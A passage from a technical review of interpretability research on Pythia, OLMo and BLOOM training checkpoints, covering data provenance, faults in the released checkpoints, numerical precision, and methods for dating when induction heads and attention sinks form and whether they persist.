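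The legal position of the Pile is uncertain because it includes Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books, many of them in copyright. In August 2023 the site that hosted Books3 removed it after a complaint from the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group. In March 2025 EleutherAI's instructions still linked to the tokenized files, which decode to the same text. Pythia's Apache licence covers the code and models but not the books. Ai2 distributes Dolma under an open-data licence that requires attribution, but that licence covers the collection, and the individual pages keep whatever copyright they had. Anyone planning a long study of Pythia has reason to keep a private copy of the data in case it becomes unavailable, and to take legal advice before making one.

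### Packing, and what "seen before step t" means

EleutherAI prepared Pythia's training data by joining the shuffled documents end to end and cutting the result into sequences of equal length, which is called packing. A sequence may contain several short documents or a piece from the middle of a long one. Attention crosses document boundaries within a sequence, so a model predicting the start of a recipe can attend to an unrelated court ruling that precedes it.

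It is unclear whether anything marks the boundaries between documents. According to the README, a special token separates them, but Lesci and colleagues describe the sequences as having no such token. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, another personal page, notes that the index supplied with the preshuffled files can't be used to find the boundaries, because it treats the whole corpus as a single document. Searching a few extracted batches for the token will show whether it is there. If it isn't, these files alone cannot show whether two names occurred in the same document or only in the same sequence.

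This affects the label "seen before step *t*", which most claims about data depend on. Suppose a 3,000-token biography is split between two sequences. The training library can shuffle sequences as well as documents, so the first half might be in batch 2,000 and the second in batch 90,000. At step 10,000 the model has been trained on the half about the subject's childhood but not the half about her career, so a single label for the whole document would be wrong for one of them.

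For the deduplicated models, the second pass through the corpus makes exact matching unreliable. Lesci and colleagues note that the second pass contains the same documents as the first but not necessarily the same sequences, because packing can cut the documents in different places. A researcher who looks up a sequence from step 120,000 may find no earlier copy and label it as new, although the model has already trained on every sentence in it. Searching for shorter passages avoids most of this problem. Ai2 cuts OLMo's text into fixed sequences before shuffling them, so a second pass repeats the same sequences.

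The start of the second pass is also uncertain. The size of the corpus implies about step 98,700, but Lesci and colleagues give step 95,000. The configuration that Biderman and colleagues published for Pythia may explain the difference, because it assigns 96.9% of the data to training and the rest to validation and testing. If EleutherAI applied that split, one pass would take about 95,650 steps. Anyone comparing checkpoints from before and after the boundary should leave out those between steps 95,000 and 99,000, or find the boundary by reading the batches.

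The spacing of the checkpoints also limits how precisely a change in the model can be traced to its training data. After step 1,000, consecutive Pythia checkpoints are about a million sequences apart, and a change between them could come from any part of that text.

### Faults in the published checkpoints

Some faults affect only old releases. The step labels are doubled at three v0 sizes, so a circuit that forms after 1,000 updates appears at "step 2000". By the end of v0 training, the learning rate had fallen to zero for the 6.9B and 12B models but only to a tenth of its peak for the smaller ones. If a circuit kept changing late in training in the v0 2.8B model but settled in the 6.9B, the 2.8B model's larger final updates could be the reason. Biderman and colleagues reran all their paper's analyses on the new models.

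#### Different starting weights at 6.9B and 12B

The current Pythia release has a fault that affects comparisons between model sizes. The Pythia paper lists one initialisation method for all models. According to *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, which cites GitHub issue 135, the configurations for the 6.9B and 12B models left out a value, so these two were initialised differently. If an attention head forms later in the 6.9B model than in the 2.8B, the difference in initialisation could be a cause, as could the difference in size.

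The step-0 checkpoints can help check this. The paper's named method, "small-init", draws most weights with a standard deviation of √(2/(5*d*)), where *d* is the length of the model's internal vectors. For the 6.9B model, *d* is 4,096, which gives about 0.0099. A clearly different standard deviation for these weights in the step-0 file would confirm the fault.

#### The 2.8B models

Lesci and colleagues used the deduplicated models but left out the 2.8B because they found a possible mismatch between its checkpoints and the data order. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* says EleutherAI probably trained this "deduplicated" model on the standard Pile, which would explain the mismatch.

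The page's author tested this by training the published step-0 weights on each corpus in turn and measuring how far the resulting weights were from EleutherAI's. With 16 GPUs, the distance was 2.36 for the standard Pile and 2.63 for the deduplicated one. The standard Pile gave the smaller distance in every setup the author tried with both corpora. As a control, the author repeated the test with the deduplicated 70M model. This time the deduplicated Pile gave the smaller distance, 3.89 at step 128, compared with 5.06 for the standard Pile.

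These differences are small, and none of the runs reproduced the published weights exactly. Changing how the GPUs divided up each batch reduced the distance on the standard Pile from 3.75 to 2.36, a much larger change than switching the corpus made. But the difference always went in the same direction, and it reversed in the control, so the author's verdict of "convincing but not conclusive" seems fair. If the finding is right, comparing the two 2.8B models cannot show the effect of deduplication, and counts from the deduplicated corpus are wrong for both.

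This kind of test takes little compute for small models. Based on the Pythia paper's figures, 128 training steps of the 70M model take less than half an hour on one A100 GPU. However, the test cannot confirm the order of the data, because two versions of the deduplicated corpus with the sequences in different orders gave almost the same distance (3.89 and 3.93).

A better test of the order is whether the loss on sampled batches drops at the first checkpoint after the step at which the model supposedly trained on them, compared with the loss on text it never saw. A model usually predicts a sequence slightly better just after training on it, and Lesci and colleagues expect this in any normally trained model. The Pile's original validation set can serve as the unseen text, since Pythia's developers confirmed to Lesci and colleagues that they had not trained on it. The effect is small, so the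 test needs many sequences.

*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* reports that the repository for the standard 2.8B model holds the weights in several formats, all of them faulty. In the single-file formats, every checkpoint contains the same weights, which are almost those of the finished deduplicated model. In the format that splits the weights over several files, each checkpoint is a copy of the deduplicated model at the same step. A researcher who loads the single-file weights will see a circuit fully formed at step 0. With the split files, the circuit will develop exactly as it does in the deduplicated model, which could pass for a perfect replication. According to the paper, EleutherAI is fixing the files, so the download date matters for any result on this model.

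#### The 14M and 31M models

*Pythia: what the released paths let us see* reports that, until late February 2026, the "pythia-14m" and "pythia-31m" repositories held models trained on the deduplicated Pile, although EleutherAI described them as standard. EleutherAI then moved those models to repositories with names ending in "-deduped" and put standard models in their place. EleutherAI's PolyPythias list supports this account. For the 70M, 160M and 410M models, the list begins with the original standard model and continues with seeds 1 to 9, but for 14M and 31M it begins with the "-deduped" model.

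The same download command has therefore returned different models at different times. Also, in published comparisons between the original run and the other seeds at these two sizes, both the seed and the data differ.

The error may have affected a finding about timing. Nicolini and colleagues found that the weights of Pythia's output layer split abruptly into two clusters, at about step 80,000 in the 70M model and step 105,000 in the 160M. They believed that their 14M and 31M models had trained on the standard Pile and the two larger ones on the deduplicated Pile, so they did not compare the timing across all four sizes, and they suggested that duplicated text might delay the split. If the 2026 account is correct, all four models had trained on deduplicated text, so deduplication can't explain any difference between them and the timing could have been compared across all four sizes.

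#### Duplicate checkpoints in BLOOM

BLOOM, an older multilingual family, has similar faults. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) examined 40 checkpoints from five sizes of BLOOM and found that 10 of them formed five pairs of identical files. In the 560M model, for example, steps 10,000 and 500,000 had the same weights. The researchers couldn't tell which label in each pair was correct, so they dropped both checkpoints.

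The lost checkpoints left gaps at important points in training. In the 1.1B model, which lost no checkpoints, one measure of how far languages share representations jumped from 0.13 to 0.79 between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The 1.7B model lost four of its eight checkpoints, including the two earliest, and its first usable one is at step 50,000. We cannot tell from the data whether a similar jump had begun before then.

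#### Resuming a run

The README offers the optimiser state only for the final step, but *Pythia: what the released paths let us see* reports that EleutherAI's repositories in the training library's own format now include optimiser states for many earlier steps. Coverage and naming are inconsistent. Before relying on a saved state, a researcher should rerun one training step from it and check that the loss and resulting weights match the original run.

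### Numerical precision

The format used to load the weights can also distort a curve or leave gaps in it, as happened when Xu got undefined scores for the nearly untrained Pythia 1B. Early checkpoints are most at risk when the score is a ratio of two very small attention values.

The two common 16-bit formats, fp16 and bf16, fail in different ways. The smallest positive number that fp16 can store is about 0.00000006, and anything much smaller becomes zero. bf16 can store far smaller numbers but keeps only two or three significant digits. Its values are 0.004 apart between 0.5 and 1, and 0.016 apart between 2 and 4, so a loss near 3 nats may fall by 0.005 without appearing to change. This rounding hardly matters for a jump of 0.4 nats, but it could hide the slight effect of training on a sequence once.

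Lesci and colleagues loaded every model in bf16 so that the different sizes would be comparable. For attention scores, using 32-bit numbers at every checkpoint is safer. Switching precision partway through training could create a step in the curve. Small models need little memory at 32 bits, about 4 GB for the 1B, but the 12B needs 48 GB.

### Checklist

| Check | Fault | What it looks like in a plot |
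|---|---|---|
| Record the commit hash of every model and dataset | Replaced files, as with Pythia 14M and 31M | The same script gives a different curve at a later date |
| Compare the weights at all steps of a run | Duplicate checkpoints, as in BLOOM and the standard Pythia 2.8B | A flat line, or exactly equal scores at distant steps |
| Compare the weights with those of the standard or deduplicated counterpart | One model copied into the other's repository | Two curves that match in every small wobble |
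| Score step 0 | Trained weights with an early label | The circuit is there before training begins |
| Count updates and tokens separately | Doubled step labels in Pythia v0 | A change that depends on the number of updates comes twice as late as in the current release, in both labelled steps and tokens |
| Measure the spread of the initial weights | Different initialisation at 6.9B and 12B | A trend across sizes has a kink after 2.8B |
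| Count the rows in a batch and decode some | Missing data or the wrong tokenizer | High loss on ordinary text at every checkpoint |
| Measure the loss on a batch before and after its step | Wrong corpus or data order | No drop at the expected checkpoint |
| Search for short passages, not whole sequences | Packing and the second pass | The model predicts "unseen" text as well as text it has read |
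| Use 32-bit numbers throughout | Rounding | Gaps or wild spikes at the first few checkpoints |

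## Dating the formation of induction heads

Published dates for induction heads in Pythia range from about 0.8 billion to more than 6 billion training tokens, even though most come from the same public checkpoints. Most of this spread comes from differences in method rather than real differences between the models. Researchers score heads in different ways and, more importantly, use different rules to turn a rising score into a date.

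### Scoring induction

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, use three measures. All of them start from a block of *n* random tokens, normally 50, followed by an exact copy of the block. The prefix-matching score of a head is

PS = (1/*n*) Σ *α*(*i*, *i* − *n* + 1), summed over *i* from *n* + 1 to 2*n*,

where *α*(*i*, *j*) is the share of its attention that the head at position *i* pays to position *j*. The current token last appeared at position *i* − *n*, so the next position, *i* − *n* + 1, holds the token that followed it. A score of 1 means that the head puts all its attention there throughout the second copy.

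The score has to be compared with chance. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 50 to 100 positions scores a little over 0.01. Chance is much higher in the models with very short contexts that Aoyama and colleagues also trained. They calculated that with a context of four tokens, a head needs a score of about 0.72 to count as better than random.

Logit attribution measures the other half of the definition, copying. Take the head's output *h* and multiply it by the head's output weights *W_O* and by the unembedding matrix *U*, which converts the model's internal vectors into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary:

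*c* = *h* *W_O* *U*.

Aoyama and colleagues centre these contributions, keep the positive ones, and compare the amount for the correct next token with the amount for the other tokens in the test sequence. This captures only the head's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers. The measure usually agrees closely with prefix matching. But in a few models trained on artificial data, heads scored low on prefix matching and high on logit attribution, so both are worth reporting.

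Associative recall ignores individual heads and tests the whole model. It is the share of tokens in the second copy that the model predicts correctly:

AR = (1/*n*) Σ 1[top prediction at *i* = *x_i*], over the same positions.

A variant uses the average rank of the correct token among all 50,257 in the vocabulary. Rank is more sensitive than accuracy, which stays at zero even if the model learns enough to move the correct token from last place to second. In one run with 512 sequences per batch, the model never seemed to learn the task when judged by accuracy, but the average rank improved abruptly.

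Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, uses a different test text. Each of 2,000 sequences has 256 tokens: random filler, a pair A B, more filler, and A again. The score, called selectivity, divides the head's attention to B by an even share:

selectivity = *a* / (1/(*T* − *k*)),

where *a* is the attention to the target, *T* is the number of tokens in the context and *k* is the number of target positions. With 256 tokens and one target, an even share is 1/255, so a selectivity of 50 means that the head puts about 20% of its attention on B.

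This formula can't give a value above 255, yet Xu reports values in the millions for some previous-token heads. The code probably divides by the head's actual attention to the other positions, which can be close to zero. In that case, a selectivity of 50 corresponds to about 16% of the head's attention, and a selectivity of 172 to about 40% instead of the 67% that the formula implies. Anyone repeating the measurement should take the definition from the published code.

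### Turning a curve into a date

Aoyama and colleagues fit three connected straight lines to the prefix-matching curve, one each for the early flat stretch, the rise and the plateau. They date emergence to the onset of the rise, where the first two lines meet. Xu dates it to when the score passes a fixed threshold, which happens partway up the rise.

The two rules can give very different dates for the same head. Suppose a prefix-matching score stays at 0.02 until 0.8 billion tokens and then climbs in a straight line to 0.8 at 3 billion. The onset is at 0.8 billion tokens, but the score crosses a threshold of 0.1 at 1.03 billion and a threshold of 0.5 at 2.15 billion.

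A threshold date also depends on how steep the rise is. In experiments on repeated word pairs, Aoyama and colleagues found that more repetition in the training text made the rise steeper but had no significant effect on when it began. Under a threshold rule, more repetition would therefore seem to make induction heads form earlier.

Whichever rule a researcher uses, the score is known only at the saved checkpoints, so the date is an interval between two of them. If the first checkpoint already passes, it gives only a latest possible date. A fitted knot may fall at a precise step between two checkpoints, but only because the fit assumes that the curve consists of straight lines. Fitting the lines against the logarithm of the step would move the knot.

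Intervals also limit claims about order, because we can say that one event came before another only if its interval ends before the other's begins. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) followed Pythia 160M and 410M through 22 checkpoints each. In both models, the previous-token score rose from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000. Over the same interval, a pattern in the previous-token head's weights related to how it handles position went from unremarkable to among the strongest in the model. The paper concludes that neither change leads at this resolution. One may well have come first, but Pythia has no public checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000 that could show it.

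### The 2022 window in Pythia steps

Olsson and colleagues' window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens corresponds to steps 1,192 to 2,384 in Pythia, and the only public checkpoint in that range is step 2,000. A change that lasted the whole window would appear as a low score at step 1,000, an intermediate one at step 2,000 and a high one at step 3,000.

The window marks the steepest part of a change in the model's predictions, so the heads could have started to strengthen before it. Olsson and colleagues chose it from the slope of the token-loss difference, and more than three quarters of the final difference arises inside it. Barez and colleagues still give the same window in their November 2026 survey, as a figure for the models in the 2022 study. They are right to tie it to those models, because the batches and data differed from Pythia's.

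Dating the change more precisely in Pythia requires training another copy. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found the available checkpoints too far apart around the formation of induction heads, and instead used a newly trained Pythia 14M with more frequent checkpoints. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) retrained Pythia models from 14M to 160M with the original settings and data order. In one set of experiments, they treat steps 1,400 to 1,500 (2.9 to 3.1 billion tokens) as the emergence window. The public release has no checkpoints in that range.

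Retraining is practical for the smallest models, but a retrained model may diverge from the original, so researchers need to compare the two at public checkpoints such as steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000.

### Predicting the onset from batch and context size

Aoyama and colleagues asked whether the onset can be predicted before training starts. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50M, 125M and 350M parameters on a billion tokens each, varying the number of sequences per batch from 4 to 512 and the context size from 4 to 2,048 tokens. Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads. The researchers combined the rest with six public Pythia models, from 70M to 6.9B, which made 35 models in all. A regression on the logarithms gave

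*U* = e^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 *C*^0.62),

where *U* is the number of training steps at the onset, *B* is the number of sequences per batch and *C* is the number of tokens per sequence. Multiplying by *B* × *C* turns this into tokens:

*N* = e^13.26 *B*^0.63 *C*^0.38.

According to these formulas, doubling the batch size makes the onset come 23% earlier in steps but 55% later in tokens. A model trained with large batches will therefore look early on a plot against steps and late on a plot against tokens. In the measured runs, the onset came after about 20,000 steps, or 21 million tokens, with 16 sequences of 64 tokens per batch. With 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, it came after about 810 steps, or 430 million tokens. Across three seeds, the onset typically varied by only 2% to 16%, depending on the configuration.

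For Pythia, *B* is 1,024 and *C* is 2,048, so

ln *U* = 13.26 − 0.37 × 6.93 − 0.62 × 7.62 = 5.97,

which gives about 391 steps, or 0.82 billion tokens. The paper's unrounded coefficients give 409 steps, or 0.86 billion. The choice of score makes little difference here. Separate regressions for the other measures put the onset at 425 steps for logit attribution, 451 for recall accuracy and 324 for the average rank.

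#### Is this a prediction for Pythia?

It isn't an independent one, because six of the 35 fitted models are Pythia models. These six also strongly influence the result, because their batches contain four times as many tokens as the largest batches among the other 29.

Aoyama and colleagues also fitted the same formula to six of their own configurations, with three seeds each and without Pythia, which allows a fairer check. The average coefficients from those fits (13.54, 0.470 and 0.589) put Pythia's onset at about 327 steps, or 0.69 billion tokens. That is only 16% below 391, even though Pythia's batch size is well outside the range of the six configurations. Both numbers fall between the public checkpoints at steps 256 and 512, which are too far apart to determine which number is closer to the actual onset.

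#### How good is the fit?

The paper reports a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed token counts, which overstates the formula's accuracy. Tokens are steps times *B* × *C*, so the same product appears in both numbers, and they would correlate well even if the formula for steps were mediocre. Predicting steps for models left out of the fit is a better test. The formula then accounts for between 77% and 93% of the variance, depending on which models are left out, which is still good. But all six Pythia models have the same batch and context size, so leaving one out while keeping others in is a weak test of how well the formula works for a new configuration.

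Model size had no significant effect. Its exponent was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.125. At the two ends of that interval, a model 100 times as large would reach the onset in 45% fewer steps or 78% more, so a large effect looks unlikely but a moderate one is possible. A small effect would be hard to detect, because every model above 350M comes from Pythia, whose checkpoints around the onset are a factor of two apart. The range from 50M to 7B is also only a factor of 140, although the paper describes it as more than three orders of magnitude.

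The formula has no term for the learning rate, and Aoyama and colleagues trained all their own models with the same peak rate. The formula may also fail for long contexts. With 128 sequences per batch, lengthening the context beyond a certain point seemed to delay the onset, perhaps because the head then has more positions to search.

### Three models with a billion active parameters

Xu's June 2026 study of when attention circuits form applies the selectivity test to Pythia 1B, the July 2024 version of OLMo 1B, and OLMoE. It describes ten checkpoints per model, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, but lists only nine each for Pythia and OLMo and eight for OLMoE. A model reaches the induction milestone at the first of these checkpoints where at least three heads have a selectivity of 50 or more. This happens at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B, 23 billion in OLMo 1B and 20 billion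 in OLMoE.

The threshold of 50 comes from Pythia 410M, where ablating all heads above it reduced accuracy on the test to zero. It fits the other models less well. In Pythia 1B, for example, Xu found that the full effect required ablating all six heads above 30, not just the three above 50. The finished models also get only 1% to 5% of the test items right, so an ablation can remove little accuracy.

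#### One head in Pythia 1B

The most selective induction head in the finished Pythia 1B is L4.H4 (layer 4, head 4). Its scores show how much the estimated formation date depends on the dating rule. The token counts below come from the step numbers because some of Xu's counts are wrong. Participation ratio, in the last column, measures how varied the head's output is.

| Step | Tokens | Selectivity | Participation ratio |
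|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.13B | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 256 | 0.54B | 0.2 | 27.4 |
| 512 | 1.07B | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| 3,000 | 6.29B | 171.8 | 48.1 |
| 10,000 | 20.97B | 150.7 | 35.6 |
| 143,000 | 299.89B | 181.6 | 28.3 |

L4.H4 passes the threshold of 50 somewhere between 1.07 and 6.29 billion tokens. Reporting only "6 billion" leaves out that the crossing could have happened after about a sixth as much training.

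Another measurement in the same paper narrows down when the model first had an induction head, but not when L4.H4 became one. Xu checked the noise in the selectivity score at five checkpoints, including step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens). The highest selectivity of any head at that step was 125, so at least one induction head had formed by then. It may have been L4.H4, but it could also have been L5.H7, which was almost as selective at step 3,000 and later faded.

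The earliest possible date is less certain. In an account of how the circuit changes, Xu writes that heads first pass the screen at about 6 billion tokens, which implies that none had passed at step 512. But a different table in the paper shows Pythia 1B with one of its three final heads by 0.5 billion tokens. Rescoring steps 256 and 512 would take little compute and would resolve the contradiction.

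An onset rule, which dates a head from when its selectivity first rises above the noise, gives a much earlier date for L4.H4. Xu estimated the noise by measuring attention to random positions instead of the correct one, and 99% of those scores were below about 2 at every checkpoint tested. At step 256, L4.H4's attention to B was below an even share. By step 512, its selectivity was 3.9, which is small but above the noise. Its rise therefore began between 0.54 and 1.07 billion tokens, a range that includes the 0.82 billion given by Aoyama and colleagues' formula.

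#### One, two or three heads

Another difficulty, seen in OLMo 1B, is deciding how many induction heads must be present. Xu's date of 23 billion tokens is the first sampled checkpoint with three. Among heads that survive to the end of training, the paper counts one by 2 billion tokens and two by 10 billion. Elsewhere, the paper gives about 10 billion tokens as the point where induction first appears. The latest possible date for this training run is therefore 2, 10 or 23 billion tokens, depending on the number of heads required and the table consulted.

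### Why the published dates differ

| Study | Models | What the date marks | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aoyama and colleagues | Pythia, six sizes | onset of prefix matching, from the fitted formula | about 0.8B |
| *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* | Pythia 160M and 410M | sharp rise in previous-token and induction scores | 1B to 4B |
| *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* | seven Pythia models | rise in the average score of the top 2% of heads | about 2.1B |
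| Chen and colleagues | small Pythia models, retrained | a 100-step emergence window | 2.9B to 3.1B |
| Olsson and colleagues | 34 models of their own | steepest rise in the token-loss difference | 2.5B to 5B |
| Xu | Pythia 1B | three heads with a selectivity of 50 | by 6.3B |

The Pythia dates fit reasonably well as stages of one process. Induction heads start to strengthen between about 0.5 and 1 billion tokens, then strengthen rapidly over the next few billion. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that induction heads in most Pythia models emerge soon after 2 billion tokens, during this rapid growth. By 6.3 billion, Pythia 1B has at least five heads above Xu's threshold.

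Sparse sampling of checkpoints accounts for some of the differences. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) used eight checkpoints per model, so its date of "around step 1,000" is rough. It also averages over the top 2% of heads, which is about three heads in Pythia 160M and more in larger models. In those larger models, a few early heads can have less effect on the average.

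Researchers can also date an induction head by its connection to a previous-token head rather than by its behaviour. K-composition measures how strongly the induction head's keys read from the previous-token head's output. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) notes that earlier work tracked the same circuit in a small model, once by prefix-matching scores and once by K-composition. The connection may start to form before it is strong enough to change where the induction head attends. In the two Pythia models in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, prefix-matching scores and K-composition rose in the same window of 1 to 4 billion tokens.

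A useful date includes the head or group of heads, the score, the rule applied to the score, and the checkpoints before and after the change. For example, in Pythia 1B the selectivity of L4.H4 rises above noise between steps 256 and 512 and passes 50 between steps 512 and 3,000.

#### OLMo's first checkpoint

Aoyama and colleagues used Pythia as their only public model family because they expected OLMo's first checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, to come after the onset. The July 2024 version of OLMo 1B has an earlier first checkpoint, at step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens), but that is probably still too late. This version trains on as many tokens per step as Pythia, so for contexts of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the formula puts the onset between about 330 and 470 steps, or 0.7 to 1 billion tokens.

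OLMo 2 7B is more promising because it has early checkpoints at steps 150 and 600. At 4.2 million tokens per step, the formula predicts an onset at about step 300 for a context of 2,048 tokens and step 250 for one of 4,096, so the onset should fall between the two checkpoints. This would test the formula on a new model family, since none of the 35 models used to fit it was an OLMo model. If the prediction failed, the first thing to check would be the learning rate, since small updates during warm-up could delay the heads.

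### When a jump between checkpoints is a sharp transition

Many trained models have attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Xu counts a head as a sink if its selectivity for the first token is at least 30 and higher than its selectivity for any other pattern in the test. In OLMo 1B, the number of sinks rose from 19 of the 256 heads (7.4%) at 117 billion tokens to 180 (70.3%) at 264 billion. Xu calls this a sharp phase transition between adjacent published checkpoints.

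The two checkpoints are steps 56,000 and 126,000. At OLMo's usual spacing of 1,000 steps, there would be 69 other checkpoints between them. A steady gain of 2.3 heads every 1,000 steps, rather than a sharp increase, would produce the same two percentages.

Between the two measurements, OLMo's share of sinks rose by an average of 54 percentage points per doubling of training tokens, so at some point it must have risen at least that fast. Pythia 1B, whose rise Xu describes as gradual, went from 10.9% to 29.7% between 6.3 and 21 billion tokens, or about 11 points per doubling. Measured per billion tokens, however, Pythia's share rose faster, by 1.3 points compared with OLMo's 0.4. Whether OLMo's change looks abrupt therefore depends partly on whether training tokens are plotted on a logarithmic axis.

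Scoring more checkpoints would show whether the rise is sharp. A researcher could start at step 91,000, halfway through the gap, then score the midpoint of whichever half contains most of the rise. Six rounds of this would narrow the gap from 70,000 steps to about 1,100. If nearly all of the rise still fell within the last interval, "sharp" would be a fair description. Plotting the average attention to the first token would also help, because the count would jump if many heads drifted slowly past a selectivity of 30 at about the same time, even if no head changed suddenly.

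The order of events is more certain. OLMo 1B had three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, but fewer than half of its heads were sinks at 117 billion. OLMoE had its induction heads by 20 billion, and fewer than half of its heads were sinks at 104 billion. So in both models, it took at least five times as much training for half the heads to become sinks as it took for the induction heads to form. Xu's larger ratios, 11.5 for OLMo and 21 for OLMoE, compare the latest possible date for each event. In Pythia 1B, the first induction heads and the first sinks both appear between the sampled steps 512 and 3,000, so their order is unknown.

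Xu also found no sinks in the first two layers of any model at any checkpoint. Sinks first appeared in the middle layers or later, and layer 2 of OLMoE had none until 2.5 trillion tokens. Xu's explanation for the different curves of OLMo and OLMoE is weaker. Xu attributes the difference to architecture, on the grounds that both models trained on DCLM, a filtered web corpus. Ai2 built the first OLMo models on Dolma, so that premise needs checking. Each model also had only one training run, so the seed could have affected the curves.

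### Signals that need no named circuit

Prefix matching can find only the kind of head it was designed to find. Two other measurements can detect a change during training even if we don't know in advance what is forming.

Xu's participation ratio describes how varied a head's output is. Collect the head's output vectors for many test sequences in a matrix, compute its singular values *σ_i* (the amount of variation along each independent direction), and set *p_i* = *σ_i*² / Σ *σ_j*². The participation ratio is then

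PR = exp(−Σ *p_i* ln *p_i*).

It is 1 if the output always lies along one direction and *m* if it varies equally along *m* directions. Some software uses the same name for a different formula, (Σ *σ_i*²)² / Σ *σ_i*⁴, so values from different studies may not be comparable.

In L4.H4, the ratio rose from 2.6 to 27.4 between steps 64 and 256, before the head attended to the right token. According to Xu, selectivity passed 50 at about 12 times the token count at which the ratio rose. If each event is dated to an interval instead of a single point, that factor could be anywhere from 2 to 47. Xu reports that the ratio was high by the time selectivity passed 50 in all ten final induction heads examined across the three models.

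This makes it a hint that a head is starting to respond to its input, but it does not identify the task. In billion-parameter models, the heads with the highest ratios over all of training include many in the first two layers that have nothing to do with induction. Some first-layer heads in Pythia also have a ratio of about 60 before training, because an untrained head spreads its attention over all positions.

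The local learning coefficient, which comes from singular learning theory, applies to the whole model or a chosen part of its weights. For small *ε*, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within *ε* of a checkpoint's loss is roughly proportional to *ε^λ*, where *λ* is the coefficient. If the loss rises quadratically in all *d* directions, *λ* is *d*/2. It is lower if many changes to the weights leave the loss almost the same.

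Researchers estimate *λ* by making many small random changes to the weights and measuring how much the loss rises on average. A plateau in the estimate followed by a rise or fall suggests that training has entered a new stage, which researchers can examine with tests for particular heads. The estimate also depends on the size of the random changes and the length of the sampling run, so these settings have to stay the same at every checkpoint. Otherwise, a shift caused by the settings could be mistaken for a change in the model.

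## Checking whether induction heads persist and what they are for

Knowing when induction heads form does not establish whether the same heads still do the copying at the end of training, or how much of a model's in-context learning comes from them. Re-tests suggest that models keep the ability to copy even though many of the individual heads do not last, and that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on a different type of head.

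### Do the early heads last?

To study whether induction heads persist, Xu scored every head at each sampled checkpoint of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Tracing only the finished model's induction heads back through training would miss heads that were strong early and later faded. For each model, Xu found the first checkpoint where any head passed the selectivity threshold of 50, then compared the heads above the threshold there with those above it at the end.

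The Jaccard index measures the overlap. It is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them:

J = |early ∩ final| / |early ∪ final|.

The overlap score is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. Xu found scores of 0.33 for Pythia 1B, 0.33 for OLMo 1B and 0.29 for OLMoE.

Yet Xu also reports that two thirds of the final heads had appeared within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. Pythia 1B shows how both can be true. The published figures are consistent with five heads above the threshold at 6.3 billion tokens and three at the end, with two heads in both sets. That makes six different heads, so the Jaccard index is 2/6, or 0.33. Recall, the share of the final heads that were already present, is higher, at 2/3, because it ignores the three early heads that dropped out. A researcher who studied only the early checkpoint would therefore find most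 of the final circuit, along with three heads that would not last.

OLMo 1B has the same index for a different reason, since heads joined its circuit and none left. In that case, recall and the Jaccard index must be equal at any checkpoint. The index of 0.33 matches the recall Xu reports at 2 billion tokens. But Xu dates the circuit's formation to about 10 billion tokens, where the reported recall is 67%, so one of these figures must be wrong.

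With so few heads, one borderline case can change the index a lot. In Pythia 1B, the selectivity of L5.H7 fell from 164 to about 50. If it had stayed just above the threshold, the index would have been 3/6 instead of 2/6. Xu got index values between 0.2 and 0.5 with thresholds from 30 to 100. Even the low values are far above chance. If the five early heads and three final ones were picked at random from Pythia 1B's 128 heads, the two sets would share only about 0.1 heads on average.

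Some of the changes are too large to be threshold effects. The two most selective early heads in OLMoE fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, while another head rose from 25 to 165. By contrast, no head that became an attention sink stopped being one, and the number of sinks only grew, for example from 7 to 63 in Pythia 1B.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, 2025) saw similar fading in a 1B model that they trained from scratch with Pythia's settings and saved every 100 steps. Twelve of its 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 early in training, and many then declined. In two more runs with different seeds, 8 and 9 heads reached that level. The token-loss difference in those two runs peaked at 0.45 nats at step 1,600 and then stayed near 0.42, so the models kept nearly all of this advantage while individual heads weakened.

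### What faded heads do later

A head may stop attending to the right token and still contribute to the prediction in another way. To check this, Xu set the outputs of selected heads to zero and measured the change in accuracy on the synthetic induction test. The table gives results for the finished models. The z-score is the number of standard deviations between this change in accuracy and the average change from zeroing random heads in the same layers.

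| Model | Heads removed | Change in accuracy, percentage points | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | three faded heads, now attention sinks | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Pythia 1B | final induction heads | −3.8 | −2.9 |
| OLMoE | L10.H2, faded, now a sink | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE | L6.H1, faded, now a duplicate-token head | −3.1 | −5.5 |
| OLMoE | L3.H15, a duplicate-token head throughout | −3.2 | −5.6 |

Earlier in training, removing the three faded heads in Pythia 1B caused a 10.2-point drop. They then became attention sinks, and by the end of training removing them made no clear difference. L6.H1 in OLMoE instead became a duplicate-token head, which attends from a token to its earlier occurrence. In [A][B] ... [A], it attends from the second [A] to the first rather than to [B]. The model still depended on this head even though its induction selectivity had fallen to 1.

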